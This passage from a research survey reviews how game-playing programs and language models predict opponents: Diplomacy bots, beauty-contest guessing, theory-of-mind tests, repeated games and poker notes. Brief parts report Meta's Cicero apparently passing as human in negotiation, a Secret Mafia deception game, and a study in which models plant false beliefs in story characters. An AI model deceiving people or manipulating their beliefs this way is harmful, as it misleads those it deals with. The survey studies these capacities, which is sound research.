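Recent work has concentrated on measuring the problem. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) used more than 100,000 human games to train stand-ins for human partners, so researchers can test a program without recruiting people each time. Its baselines include the language model DeepSeek-R1. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares the moves programs make with the moves they would make if they took hints literally, which can reveal reliance on a code. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which people preferred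 partners that followed written rules to partners that had learned by trial and error, even though the two kinds scored similarly.

### Diplomacy

In the game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map of Europe and give their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, so neighbours do better if they coordinate, even though only one player can win outright. Meta's researchers first studied the version in which players communicate only through their moves.

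Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version with the same map and nearly the same rules, DORA was better than the best people. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single program based on human play, but a single DORA did poorly against six of those programs. DORA had apparently learned an equilibrium that worked only if the others followed it too. The evidence is unusually clear because the same method succeeded on the same map when there was nobody to cooperate with.

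Starting from human games and then switching to ordinary self-play did not solve the problem, because the program drifted away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore had their program, Diplodocus, choose strategies that maximise

expected reward − λ × distance from human play.

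The distance is measured from the moves that a network trained on human games would make. Suppose people support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking is worth one point more. The formula gives a 23% chance of attacking when λ is 1 and an 86% chance when λ is 0.25. Diplodocus used higher values of λ when modelling the other players and a low one when choosing its own moves, so it predicted roughly human behaviour and searched for a strong reply.

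In 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus earned the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. It combined planning based on a model of human play with a language model that wrote its messages. According to Payne's article in Engelsberg Ideas, the people it played online apparently didn't realise it was a machine.

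### Which problems need an opponent model?

A machine can choose well without modelling its opponent in a two-player zero-sum game if it can compute something close to an equilibrium, though a model may still increase its winnings against weak players. With more than two players, the need for a model depends mainly on how much players can gain by coordinating, and much less on whether the game is zero-sum. Six-player poker and seven-player Diplomacy are both zero-sum, but a program trained purely by self-play failed among human-like players only in Diplomacy.

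Where coordination matters, a machine has to predict how its partners are likely to act, but not necessarily explain why. Diplodocus predicted people's actions from records of what others had done in similar positions, without attributing beliefs or goals to them. This method is enough when the new partners resemble the people in the records.

Firm A needs a model of firm B for another reason when deciding whether to cut its price. Holding its price is A's safe choice, but the game is general-sum, so the reply that hurts A most may also hurt B, in which case a profit-seeking B won't choose it. If A always prepares for the worst reply, it will pass up cuts that B would have let stand.

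## How many steps of "I think that you think" do people and machines take?

If firms A and B set their prices at the same time, each has to predict the other's price. A may then want to work out what B expects, and what B thinks A expects. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition with the same difficulty, in which readers picked the prettiest faces and won by matching the other readers' choices. Economists now use a number-guessing game, called the beauty contest after Keynes's example, to measure how many steps of this reasoning people take.

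### The beauty contest

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not think about the others. She might pick at random, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, so she guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In a large group, where one player's guess barely affects the average, a level-*k* player guesses

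50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>.

These guesses approach 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium if players can pick any number in the range. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone realises this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44.4 either, and so on down to 0. But each step requires players to trust one another's reasoning a little further.

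A guess of 0 usually loses against ordinary people. In Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), students' first guesses averaged 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5, two-thirds of that average. The level-2 guess of 22.2 is very close to this, while 0 is further away than 48.

Suppose a fraction *s* of the group guesses 0 and everyone else guesses the same number *x*. Two thirds of the average is then (2/3)(1 − *s*)*x*. This is closer to 0 than to *x* only if it is less than *x*/2, which means *s* must be above one quarter. A player in such a group should guess 0 only if more than a quarter of the group, including her, will guess 0.

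With two players, each is half the group, so a player who guesses 0 always wins or ties and doesn't need to predict the other's guess.

### Expecting a mixture of opponents

Level-k reasoning assumes that each player thinks everyone else is exactly one level below her. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let players expect a mixture of lower levels. The share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution,

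*f*(*k*) = e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!,

where τ is the average number of steps. The number of players at level *k* is τ/*k* times the number one level below, so high levels become rare quickly. Camerer and his co-authors chose this pattern because each further step puts more strain on working memory. A player at level *k* knows the relative numbers at the levels below hers, but does not realise that anyone else thinks as far as she does.

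If τ is 1.5, there are one and a half times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She predicts an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess in level-k reasoning | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
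| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player's guess never falls below about 22.3, however many steps she takes. A very deep thinker has an almost accurate picture of the group, so she guesses about two thirds of its real average, which is 22.3. Going from level 3 to level 4 changes the guess by only about one, so it could be sensible to stop if another step takes even a little effort.

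### How far people go

Nagel's students played in groups of 15 to 18 for a prize of about $13 a round. Nobody guessed 0 in the first round. Almost half of the guesses were near those of level 1 or level 2, meaning one or two steps of reasoning, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or above. About a tenth of the students guessed above 67, higher than the winning number could be.

The students did take the rules into account. When the target was half the average instead of two thirds, the mean guess fell to 27.1. Nagel also tried counting steps down from 100, which gives 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, but starting from 50 explained the clusters of guesses better.

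Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Guesses fell over the rounds, but the most common guess stayed about two steps below the previous round's average. The students reasoned about as deeply each time, starting from a lower number. A player's guess can therefore fall because she has learned about the others, even without deeper reasoning.

Across 24 sets of beauty-contest data, Camerer and colleagues estimated a median of 1.61 for τ, the average number of steps players take. Values between 1 and 2 also fitted results from nearly 100 games, and the team suggested using 1.5 for new ones. But the theory does badly in the two-player contest. It predicts that everyone who takes at least one step will guess 0, which would be 78% of players if τ is 1.5, and the team acknowledges that far fewer do.

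### Are language models more sophisticated?

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 16 versions of the game taken from earlier experiments with people. The prompt described the other players, and each model answered each version 50 times. The table shows average guesses in three large-group versions where the target was two thirds of the average. The winning number is two thirds of the real people's average guess.

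| | Nagel's students | First-year economics students | Conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Winning number | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models played in a more sophisticated way than the original participants, because the models' guesses were generally closer to the equilibrium. They were closer in most of the table, but a guess can be close to the equilibrium and still far from the winning number. Against Nagel's students, Llama's average guess was the closest to the equilibrium but missed the winning number by almost 22, while GPT-4o's missed by 2.5.

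A player's guess depends on how far she can reason and how far she expects the others to reason. Someone who can work through ten steps may still guess 33 if she expects the others to choose at random, and someone who guesses 0 may have reasoned very far but badly misjudged the group. Alekseenko's group cites a study of human players which found that higher cognitive ability moved guesses towards 0. People with better judgement also guessed lower on average, but they were less inclined to choose 0 itself.

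Varying the description of the opponents helps separate these causes. Every model guessed lower against the conference audience than against the economics students, as it should have. But every model also guessed higher against the economics students than against Nagel's students, although the real economics students had guessed lower than Nagel's. The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents, but did not always estimate well how those opponents would play.

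The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents. Gemini may have guessed 7.4 because it expected the conference audience to reason well, or because it was playing the part of an expert. GPT-4o sorted all 4,000 written explanations by type. Claude described more than one but finitely many steps in 688 of its 800 answers, while Llama appealed to the equilibrium or to endless reasoning in 487. In its explanations, at least, Llama often treated its opponents as perfectly rational.

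Other models guess higher than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) placed its model players between level 0 and level 1, below human participants. The models' guesses also moved towards the equilibrium when the game was repeated. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In Alekseenko's tests of Nagel's game, an older Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) averaged 53.0, while one with 405 billion averaged 17.7.

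Scoring models on whether they win would reveal more than scoring them on how low they guess. *BehaviorBench* (2026) scores wins by having models play against recorded guesses from people on MobLab, a platform for economic games. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people guess lower when they know they face a machine, so the recorded guesses are a less reliable guide to how people play in that situation.

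### Did the models remember the answer?

Textbooks explain the beauty contest step by step, from 50 to 33 to 22 and on to 0, so a language model can repeat the argument without reasoning through it. Teo's retrieval hypothesis predicts this for any famous game.

To check whether the models were recognising the game, Alekseenko's group turned the contest into a television show in which players put up to 100 stones into a pot. In the version based on Nagel's game, GPT-4o's average barely changed, from 22.0 to 22.6, while Claude's rose from 16.2 to 17.0 and Llama's fell from 2.8 to exactly 0. The models were not relying on the game's usual wording. But the new version kept the range of 0 to 100 and the fraction of the average, and a model could easily recognise the game from those.

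The two-player version is a better test because the familiar argument is misleading there. None of the 500 explanations mentioned that 0 can never lose. Against economics students, the models' average choices ranged from 18.7 to 26.0, much as if they were playing in a large group. They may have recalled the standard reasoning when a short calculation would have given a better answer. But they could also have been copying a human mistake, since only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0 in the original experiment.

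Other games provide stronger evidence of recall. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite one study in which models performed much worse when researchers replaced named games with games that had randomly generated payoffs. In another, researchers changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the equilibrium moved, but the models kept playing the old strategy.

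### Do models hold one level throughout a game?

Teo (2026) extends the retrieval idea in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo proposes that a language model recalls a level suited to the type of game and keeps it for every round, whereas people revise their beliefs as they play. Teo tested six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models.

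In a single round of the beauty contest, larger models tended to guess lower, but only if two of the six sizes are left out. The remaining four would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. The largest model almost always guessed 44.44, which is less than one step of reasoning if the count starts at 50, but exactly two if it starts at 100.

The 3-billion-parameter model's average guess was 0.91 when Teo stored its parameters in a compressed four-bit form and 44.51 when he stored them in eight bits. If guesses were converted to levels, the same model would take about ten steps in four-bit form and less than one in eight-bit form. Teo treats the low guess as a side effect of compression. The difference is also a good reason not to infer depth of reasoning from a guess alone.

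The claim that models stay at one level comes from a different game. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing a token costs the player 0.6 but leaves the group better off. In the human data, people started by giving about half their tokens and then gave 0.91 fewer each round. The models' contributions rose slightly, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size.

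Teo varied what the models knew about the end of the game to test whether they were recalling or calculating. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when Teo announced the final round, the model kept giving as before in all but one setting. Teo infers that the model recognised the type of game without reasoning backwards from the last round.

These models did not reproduce the human decline, but that is only weak evidence that they reason at a fixed level. A player who wants only tokens does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so level 1 and level 5 players would make the same choice and this game can't be used to distinguish them. People also probably give less partly because they see others giving less, and the models played with copies of themselves, which gave them little reason to do the same.

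Teo separately tested how models respond to others by telling them the others' average contribution. For each extra token in that average, the largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7, so it could adjust to other players when it knew what they would do. The unchanged contribution in the final round is better evidence of a lack of backward induction, though a cooperative player might also keep giving. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark defect in the last round.

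### Games in which every level plays differently

A test of reasoning depth needs a game in which each level makes a different choice. Suppose two players each claim part of a set of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims certain items, level 1 claims the rest. Level 2 then claims what level 1 left, which is the same set level 0 claimed, so the choices in this game don't distinguish level 2 from level 0.

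Zhang and Sarkar built four games that avoid this for at least levels 0 to 9. In one, two players each request a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player gets 24 more for requesting exactly two less than the other, or 8 more for requesting one less. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

A model could get these answers right just by following the pattern and subtracting two each time. To detect this, Zhang and Sarkar designed a new game for five players in a ring. Each player picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 10 if it is exactly three below the left neighbour's number or 3 if it is exactly seven above the right neighbour's. Levels 0 to 3 pick 20, 17, 14 and 11. If both neighbours pick 11, picking 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18, picking 20 earns 20, and picking 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. Level 4 therefore picks 18, but a model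 that keeps subtracting three will wrongly pick 8.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro against opponents from level 0 to level 9. They either described the opponent's level or gave the model 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the share of exactly correct choices, using the least random of three sets of past moves.

| Game | Claude, told the level | Other three, told the level | All four, shown past moves |
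|---|---|---|---|
| Number request | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a prize | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

When they knew the level, three of the models usually found the right answer, even when it took many more steps than the one or two common among people. Claude usually calculated each step correctly but stopped one step early. These results are good evidence of reasoning rather than recall, because the ring game's sequence of answers was new.

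These results show how many steps the models can work through when they are told how far to go. The models might take far fewer if they had to judge the opponent themselves. The experiment had no human participants, and people might also do better than usual with such explicit instructions.

The low scores with past moves may come partly from how answers are scored. In the prize game, two players each demand between 1 and 20. If the demands total 20 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower bidder gets 80% of their demand and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent's most common demand is 19, and Zhang and Sarkar count only 18 as the correct reply. But they also made the past moves partly random. Under their formula, this opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time, and its other demands are usually lower. Against that mixture, demanding 15 earns about 10.5 on average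 and demanding 18 earns about 5.9, so a model could respond well to its opponent's actual play by choosing 15 and still be marked wrong.

The auction has the same problem. Both players pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12. Against a level-1 opponent with this randomness, the best bid is 3, but the scoring counts only 2 as correct. Between 78% and 90% of the models' bids across all levels were within one level of the answer counted as correct, so many of the apparent errors may have been reasonable replies.

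When shown past moves, all four models scored higher in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's choice. DeepSeek wrote this in 66% of trials with past moves, and was right in 21% of those, compared with 10% of the rest. It is hard to tell whether thinking about the opponent's beliefs helped, given the problems with the scoring and how much the games differ in difficulty.

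## Can machines work out what an opponent believes and wants?

Language models can follow a long chain of reasoning about an opponent when told how that opponent thinks. But a player usually has to infer an opponent's beliefs and goals from the opponent's actions.

### Reasoning backwards from an action

Suppose firm A thinks firm B is equally likely to want profit or market share. A expects a share-seeking B to match a price cut with probability 0.9 and a profit-seeking B to match with probability 0.2. A cuts its price, and B matches. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that B wants market share:

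P(share | match) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

A can use this to predict B's next reply. The chance that B matches another cut is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77, so another cut would earn A about 29 on average, against 40 from holding. If B had left the first cut unanswered, the probability that B wants market share would have fallen to 0.11. The chance that B matches the next cut would then be 0.28, and that cut would earn A about 49 on average.

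If a new owner who wants profit then buys B, A can immediately lower its estimated probability of a match to 0.2. If A only counted B's past matches, it would need to see several more cuts before its estimate fell that far.

The result depends on the probabilities A starts with. If a profit-seeking B would match 70% of the time to look tough, a match raises the probability that B wants market share to only 0.56. B's beliefs matter as well as its goals, because a profit-seeking B will also match if it wrongly expects to lose its customers for good. A therefore has to consider goals and beliefs together, and a single action often fits several combinations.

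### How programs infer goals

Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a program. It starts with a list of possible goals, works out what a sensible planner would do to reach each one, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate which goals best explain the observed actions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2011 work by Baker and Saxe as an example of the Bayesian approach. Someone has to supply the list of goals, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one.

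A learned opponent model does not need such a list. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) describes ToMnet, a neural network from 2018 that learned to predict what other agents would do from records of their behaviour. Such a network may predict well without containing anything like a belief or a goal. For example, if B's board always met the day before B matched a cut, a network could predict every match from the board's calendar without representing what B wants, but its predictions would fail as soon as the board changed its schedule.

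Modelling mental states can still help a machine act better. Xie and his co-authors also describe SymmToM, a 2022 experiment in which agents that modelled what others knew did better than agents that did not. Agents given the others' true mental states did better still, so inferring those states was part of the difficulty.

### False-belief tests

Psychologists usually test theory of mind in children with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble. Most children answer correctly from about age four or five. To do so, they must separate what Sally believes from what they know themselves.

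In 2023 Michal Kosinski, and separately Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on such stories. According to *ToMBench* (2024), these results suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone training them for it. But the stories appear in many textbooks and articles. A model could learn from these that the right answer is where the character last saw the object, without working out what the character believes, just as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by watching his questioner's face.

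A small change to the story can separate the two explanations. Suppose the basket and the box are made of glass. Sally can now see the marble when she returns, so she will go to the box, but a model that has learned the story's usual ending will still predict that she goes to the basket. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made trivial changes to theory-of-mind stories and found that language models failed on them. *FANToM* (2023) cites his work as evidence that the models' reasoning was not robust, though it adds that worked examples and step-by-step prompts improved their answers. Later tests were harder, and on one mentioned in *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly above chance.

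These failures count against the early claims, but not against every later model. False-belief stories are also an imperfect test of people. Xie and his co-authors cite psychologists who argue that the stories require skills other than understanding minds, and that someone may understand what a belief is without thinking about other people's beliefs in daily life.

### Predicting a move and then ignoring it

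A person who predicts that her opponent will play rock will normally play paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a language model may not do the same. They distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting well to what they do). Most tests for language models measure only the literal kind.

In their simplest experiment, Riemer and his co-authors tested players at rock-paper-scissors against a program that makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player that notices the pattern can earn almost 1 point a round. They measured how many points per round each player lost compared with perfect play, and how many it would have lost if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

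| Player | Predictions correct | Points lost per round | Points lost by following its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama did about as badly as a player choosing at random, although it almost always predicted the opponent's next move correctly. Random play is safe, but against this opponent it misses nearly all the available points.

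Even when Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama 3 70B which move its opponent was about to make, it lost 0.24 points a round, three times as much as a simple program that had to learn everything from experience. The models seemed to have trouble combining the payoffs with a long record of past rounds.

The small DeepSeek model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly but often mispredicted the opponent when asked. Its good play also did not hold up in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, where it predicted 89% of the opponent's moves but lost 4.8 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

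This is strong evidence that neither a good score on prediction questions nor good play guarantees the other. It reveals little about whether machines can work out an opponent's beliefs, because a program that always plays rock has none. A player can get a perfect score for functional theory of mind here by counting moves.

### Asking for a prediction first

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a coordination game. Two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

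| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 picks football** | GPT-4 earns 10, partner 7 | Both earn 0 |
| **GPT-4 picks ballet** | Both earn 0 | GPT-4 earns 7, partner 10 |

People often solve this game by taking turns. The experimenters therefore paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between football and ballet for ten rounds. GPT-4 picked football every time. It earned an average of 5 a round, but would have earned 8.5 by alternating with its partner, so selfishness can't explain the choice. It still did not alternate when the experimenters changed the option names, cover stories and payoffs.

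GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When asked for its partner's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it observed the same game between two other players. Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. This improved its coordination both with its original partner and with human players, who more often believed that they were playing with another person.

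The same researchers found that if GPT-4's partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. It did resume cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. This looks like a response to the partner's intentions, since a mistaken defection is poor evidence of a hostile goal, but GPT-4 did not have to infer the explanation because the experimenters supplied it. The remark about mistakes may also have simply prompted more generous play.

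Coordination has improved in some later models. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had models play a repeated version of the football-and-ballet game with each other. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. But two players can coordinate without modelling each other's minds, for example if both always favour the first option in the prompt.

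### The inspection game

Playing against an opponent that learns is harder, because the player's own moves change what the opponent expects. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, by Aamir Sohail and colleagues, compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents in two such games. The agents were separate runs of four models: DeepSeek's chat model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

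In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when inspected and shirking when not. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a programmed employer, which tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own inspections would affect the employee's expectations. The table shows average earnings per round.

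| Player | Asked only to choose | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

Only GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4.1 that predicted first did about as well as people. All the others earned clearly less.

Sohail and colleagues' results cast doubt on their explanation that predicting first helped the models reason better about the opponent. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. All three still earned much more when told to predict first. Without that instruction, DeepSeek worked in 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, compared with 34% for people, and an employer who learns can easily punish someone who always shirks. Having to predict may have helped mainly by making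 the models vary their choices, which fits the finding that groups that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more.

To find out how the players were choosing, the researchers fitted three learning models to their moves and checked which one predicted them best.

| Fitted model | What the player goes by | Whose choices it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Which of its own choices have paid off | DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 when asked only to choose |
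| Fictitious play | How often the opponent has made each choice | DeepSeek when predicting first |
| Influence play | The opponent's past choices, and how the player's own choice will change the next one | People, GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini when predicting first |

For Gemini without the extra instruction, none of the three did better than assuming that it worked and shirked in fixed proportions.

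The best-fitting model can still be a poor description, so the researchers also had the fitted models play the game. For people, influence play reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. For GPT-5, it reproduced how often the model worked and how much it earned, but it switched in 43% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53%. The reinforcement learning model fitted to DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek hardly worked at all, so saying that DeepSeek almost always shirks would describe it better than any theory of learning.

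### Rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of opponent

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that used level-k reasoning at level 0, 1 or 2. DeepSeek did worse than people, whether or not it predicted first. GPT-5 did better than people against all three programs, and only its score improved as the opponents became more sophisticated. For each extra level, GPT-5 gained about 0.06 points a round, while people lost 0.03 and DeepSeek lost 0.23.

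Asking DeepSeek to predict first did not raise its overall score. When it predicted first, its score fell by only 0.12 points for each level of sophistication in the opposing program, which implies that it did better against the most sophisticated program and worse against the simplest than it did without predicting.

The best-fitting model again differed between players. A model called CHASE, in which a player keeps revising an estimate of the opponent's level, fitted people and ordinary DeepSeek best. A related model of recursive reasoning fitted GPT-5 best, and fictitious play best fitted DeepSeek when it predicted first. The researchers then used CHASE to estimate what each player believed about the opponent. By the last round against each program, GPT-5's estimated beliefs were more accurate than people's. This comparison included only players classified under CHASE as capable of the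 deepest reasoning, who were 174 of the 188 GPT-5 players but only 80 of the 184 people.

GPT-5 adapted far better than the older models that Zheng and colleagues tested, though against different opponents. Its lead over people may be largely because the models had the last ten rounds written out and no time limit, while people had to remember past rounds and choose within three seconds. Sohail and his co-authors accept that the written history makes the comparison less fair.

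These experiments are good evidence that GPT-5 adjusts its play to an opponent that is adjusting to it. The evidence that it attributes beliefs to its opponent is weaker, because the players' beliefs were inferred from fitted models rather than observed. GPT-5's choices are consistent with reasoning about the opponent's beliefs, but a model that had learned to recognise common patterns of play might choose in much the same way. Within each group, players who more often adapted to the right level did not earn significantly more.

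### Can a model report what the opponent expects?

Xie, Zhao and Wilson had a model play hide-and-seek against programmed opponents. The hider and seeker each choose one of two options, and the seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one otherwise. Some of the opponents calculate the probability that the model will choose each option, so the researchers can check the model's account of the opponent's beliefs against those probabilities.

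They measured three abilities separately: winning points, forecasting the opponent's next choice and reporting what the opponent expects. A player can win with a poor forecast. If the hider will go left with probability 0.55, a seeker who estimates 0.95 makes the same choice as one who estimates 0.55.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was bad at the third task. Its reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate than answering "50%" every time. But when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, it made the best available choice 52 times out of 54, up from 36. It could also do the calculations, working out the right probability almost every time when given the opponent's exact rules.

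This is the clearest evidence that a recent model can use an opponent's beliefs without being able to infer them reliably. However, the poor reports come from 24 recorded matches, while the test with the true beliefs used only six. Using those beliefs also took little skill. A hider who expects the seeker to go left will tend to go right, so a one-line rule would have been enough to use them. Some of the opponent's beliefs may also have been impossible to recover, because different beliefs can produce the same few moves.

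Training can improve play without fixing this weakness. After training on examples of good moves, a small Qwen model scored better against an opponent that reasons about other learners, but its forecasts were still less accurate than always forecasting 50%. After another kind of training, the model forecast well when the prompt described the type of opponent, but its average squared error more than quadrupled when the researchers removed that description.

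Asking models to name the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing also had mixed results in hide-and-seek. GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per 50-round match as the hider but showed no clear gain as the seeker. Writing down a wrong theory of the opponent can make a player do worse than writing nothing. An older Qwen model lost about 27 points as the seeker and 32 as the hider when it predicted first against a program that played win-stay lose-shift.

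### Notes on opponents at the poker table

If a model writes down its theories about opponents, people can read and check them. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played poker in sessions of 100 hands, and in some sessions they could keep notes between hands. One agent wrote that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the third of poker's four betting rounds. It later kept raising with a weak hand until Doyle folded.

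Other language models graded the agents' reasoning on a scale from 0, for no opponent model, to 5, for thoughts about what opponents think of the agent. Agents with notes reached levels 3 to 5, while agents without notes stayed at 0 in all ten of their sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of behaviour. But the graders worked from the notes, and the prompt had forbidden the agents without notes to write any, so the experiment can't show whether those agents were modelling their opponents without recording it.

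The notes were also not very accurate. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 31 pointed in the right direction, which is no better than chance. Stronger descriptions did tend to be of players who differed more from the rest of the table. Agents with notes also changed their play more after first describing an opponent than agents without notes did at arbitrary points in a session, though one of the study's two tests of this found no significant change. The experiment couldn't show whether notes help a player win, because everyone at a table had the same kind of memory and one agent's winnings were another's losses.

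The agents wrote about other players' expectations and sometimes gave those expectations as reasons for bluffing. These statements attribute beliefs to other players, but they are poor evidence that the agents knew what their opponents believed. The same caution applies to what models write about their rivals in simulated nuclear crises.

Larger competitions don't settle whether machines can infer what an opponent believes and wants. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analysed 944 agents that 76 teams had entered in four games, including a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Secret Mafia, where a hidden minority tries to deceive everyone else. Many agents made invalid moves, so an agent could rise in the Secret Mafia rankings through its opponents' errors, even if it was bad at deception. The Prisoner's Dilemma rankings were more reliable, but a high rank doesn't show whether an agent inferred anyone's beliefs.

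### Changing what others believe

Somebody who understands beliefs should be able to create them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the task in the Sally story by asking models to give a character a particular belief without talking to her. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model could make Sally believe that a marble is still in the basket by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving it. Harder goals involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs, or required several beliefs at once.

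Six models attempted 600 of these tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% and was the only model to do better than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate was not statistically different from people's. People's success varied less than the models' between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which did not change the logic of the task. The sample somewhat favoured people, because the researchers had excluded anyone who failed two easy tasks at the start.

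The models also answered questions about stories in which the same goals had already been achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of creating a set of beliefs that included a false one were about an eighth of its odds of answering the matching questions correctly. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. So not all language models show the gap between knowing and acting that Riemer and his co-authors found, at least in tasks like these.

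Slater and colleagues found that every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which they call a positive sign for safety. The difference probably reflects difficulty more than honesty. People showed the same pattern, and a false belief is harder to create because the model has to control what the character doesn't see.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing belief attribution, because a model must track what each character has seen to succeed. But a model could get many answers right with the simple rule that people believe whatever they last saw. The characters had no goals for the model to infer, and they never questioned why someone kept sending them out of the room, whereas a rival firm would look for the motive.

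## Do people and machines read each other correctly?

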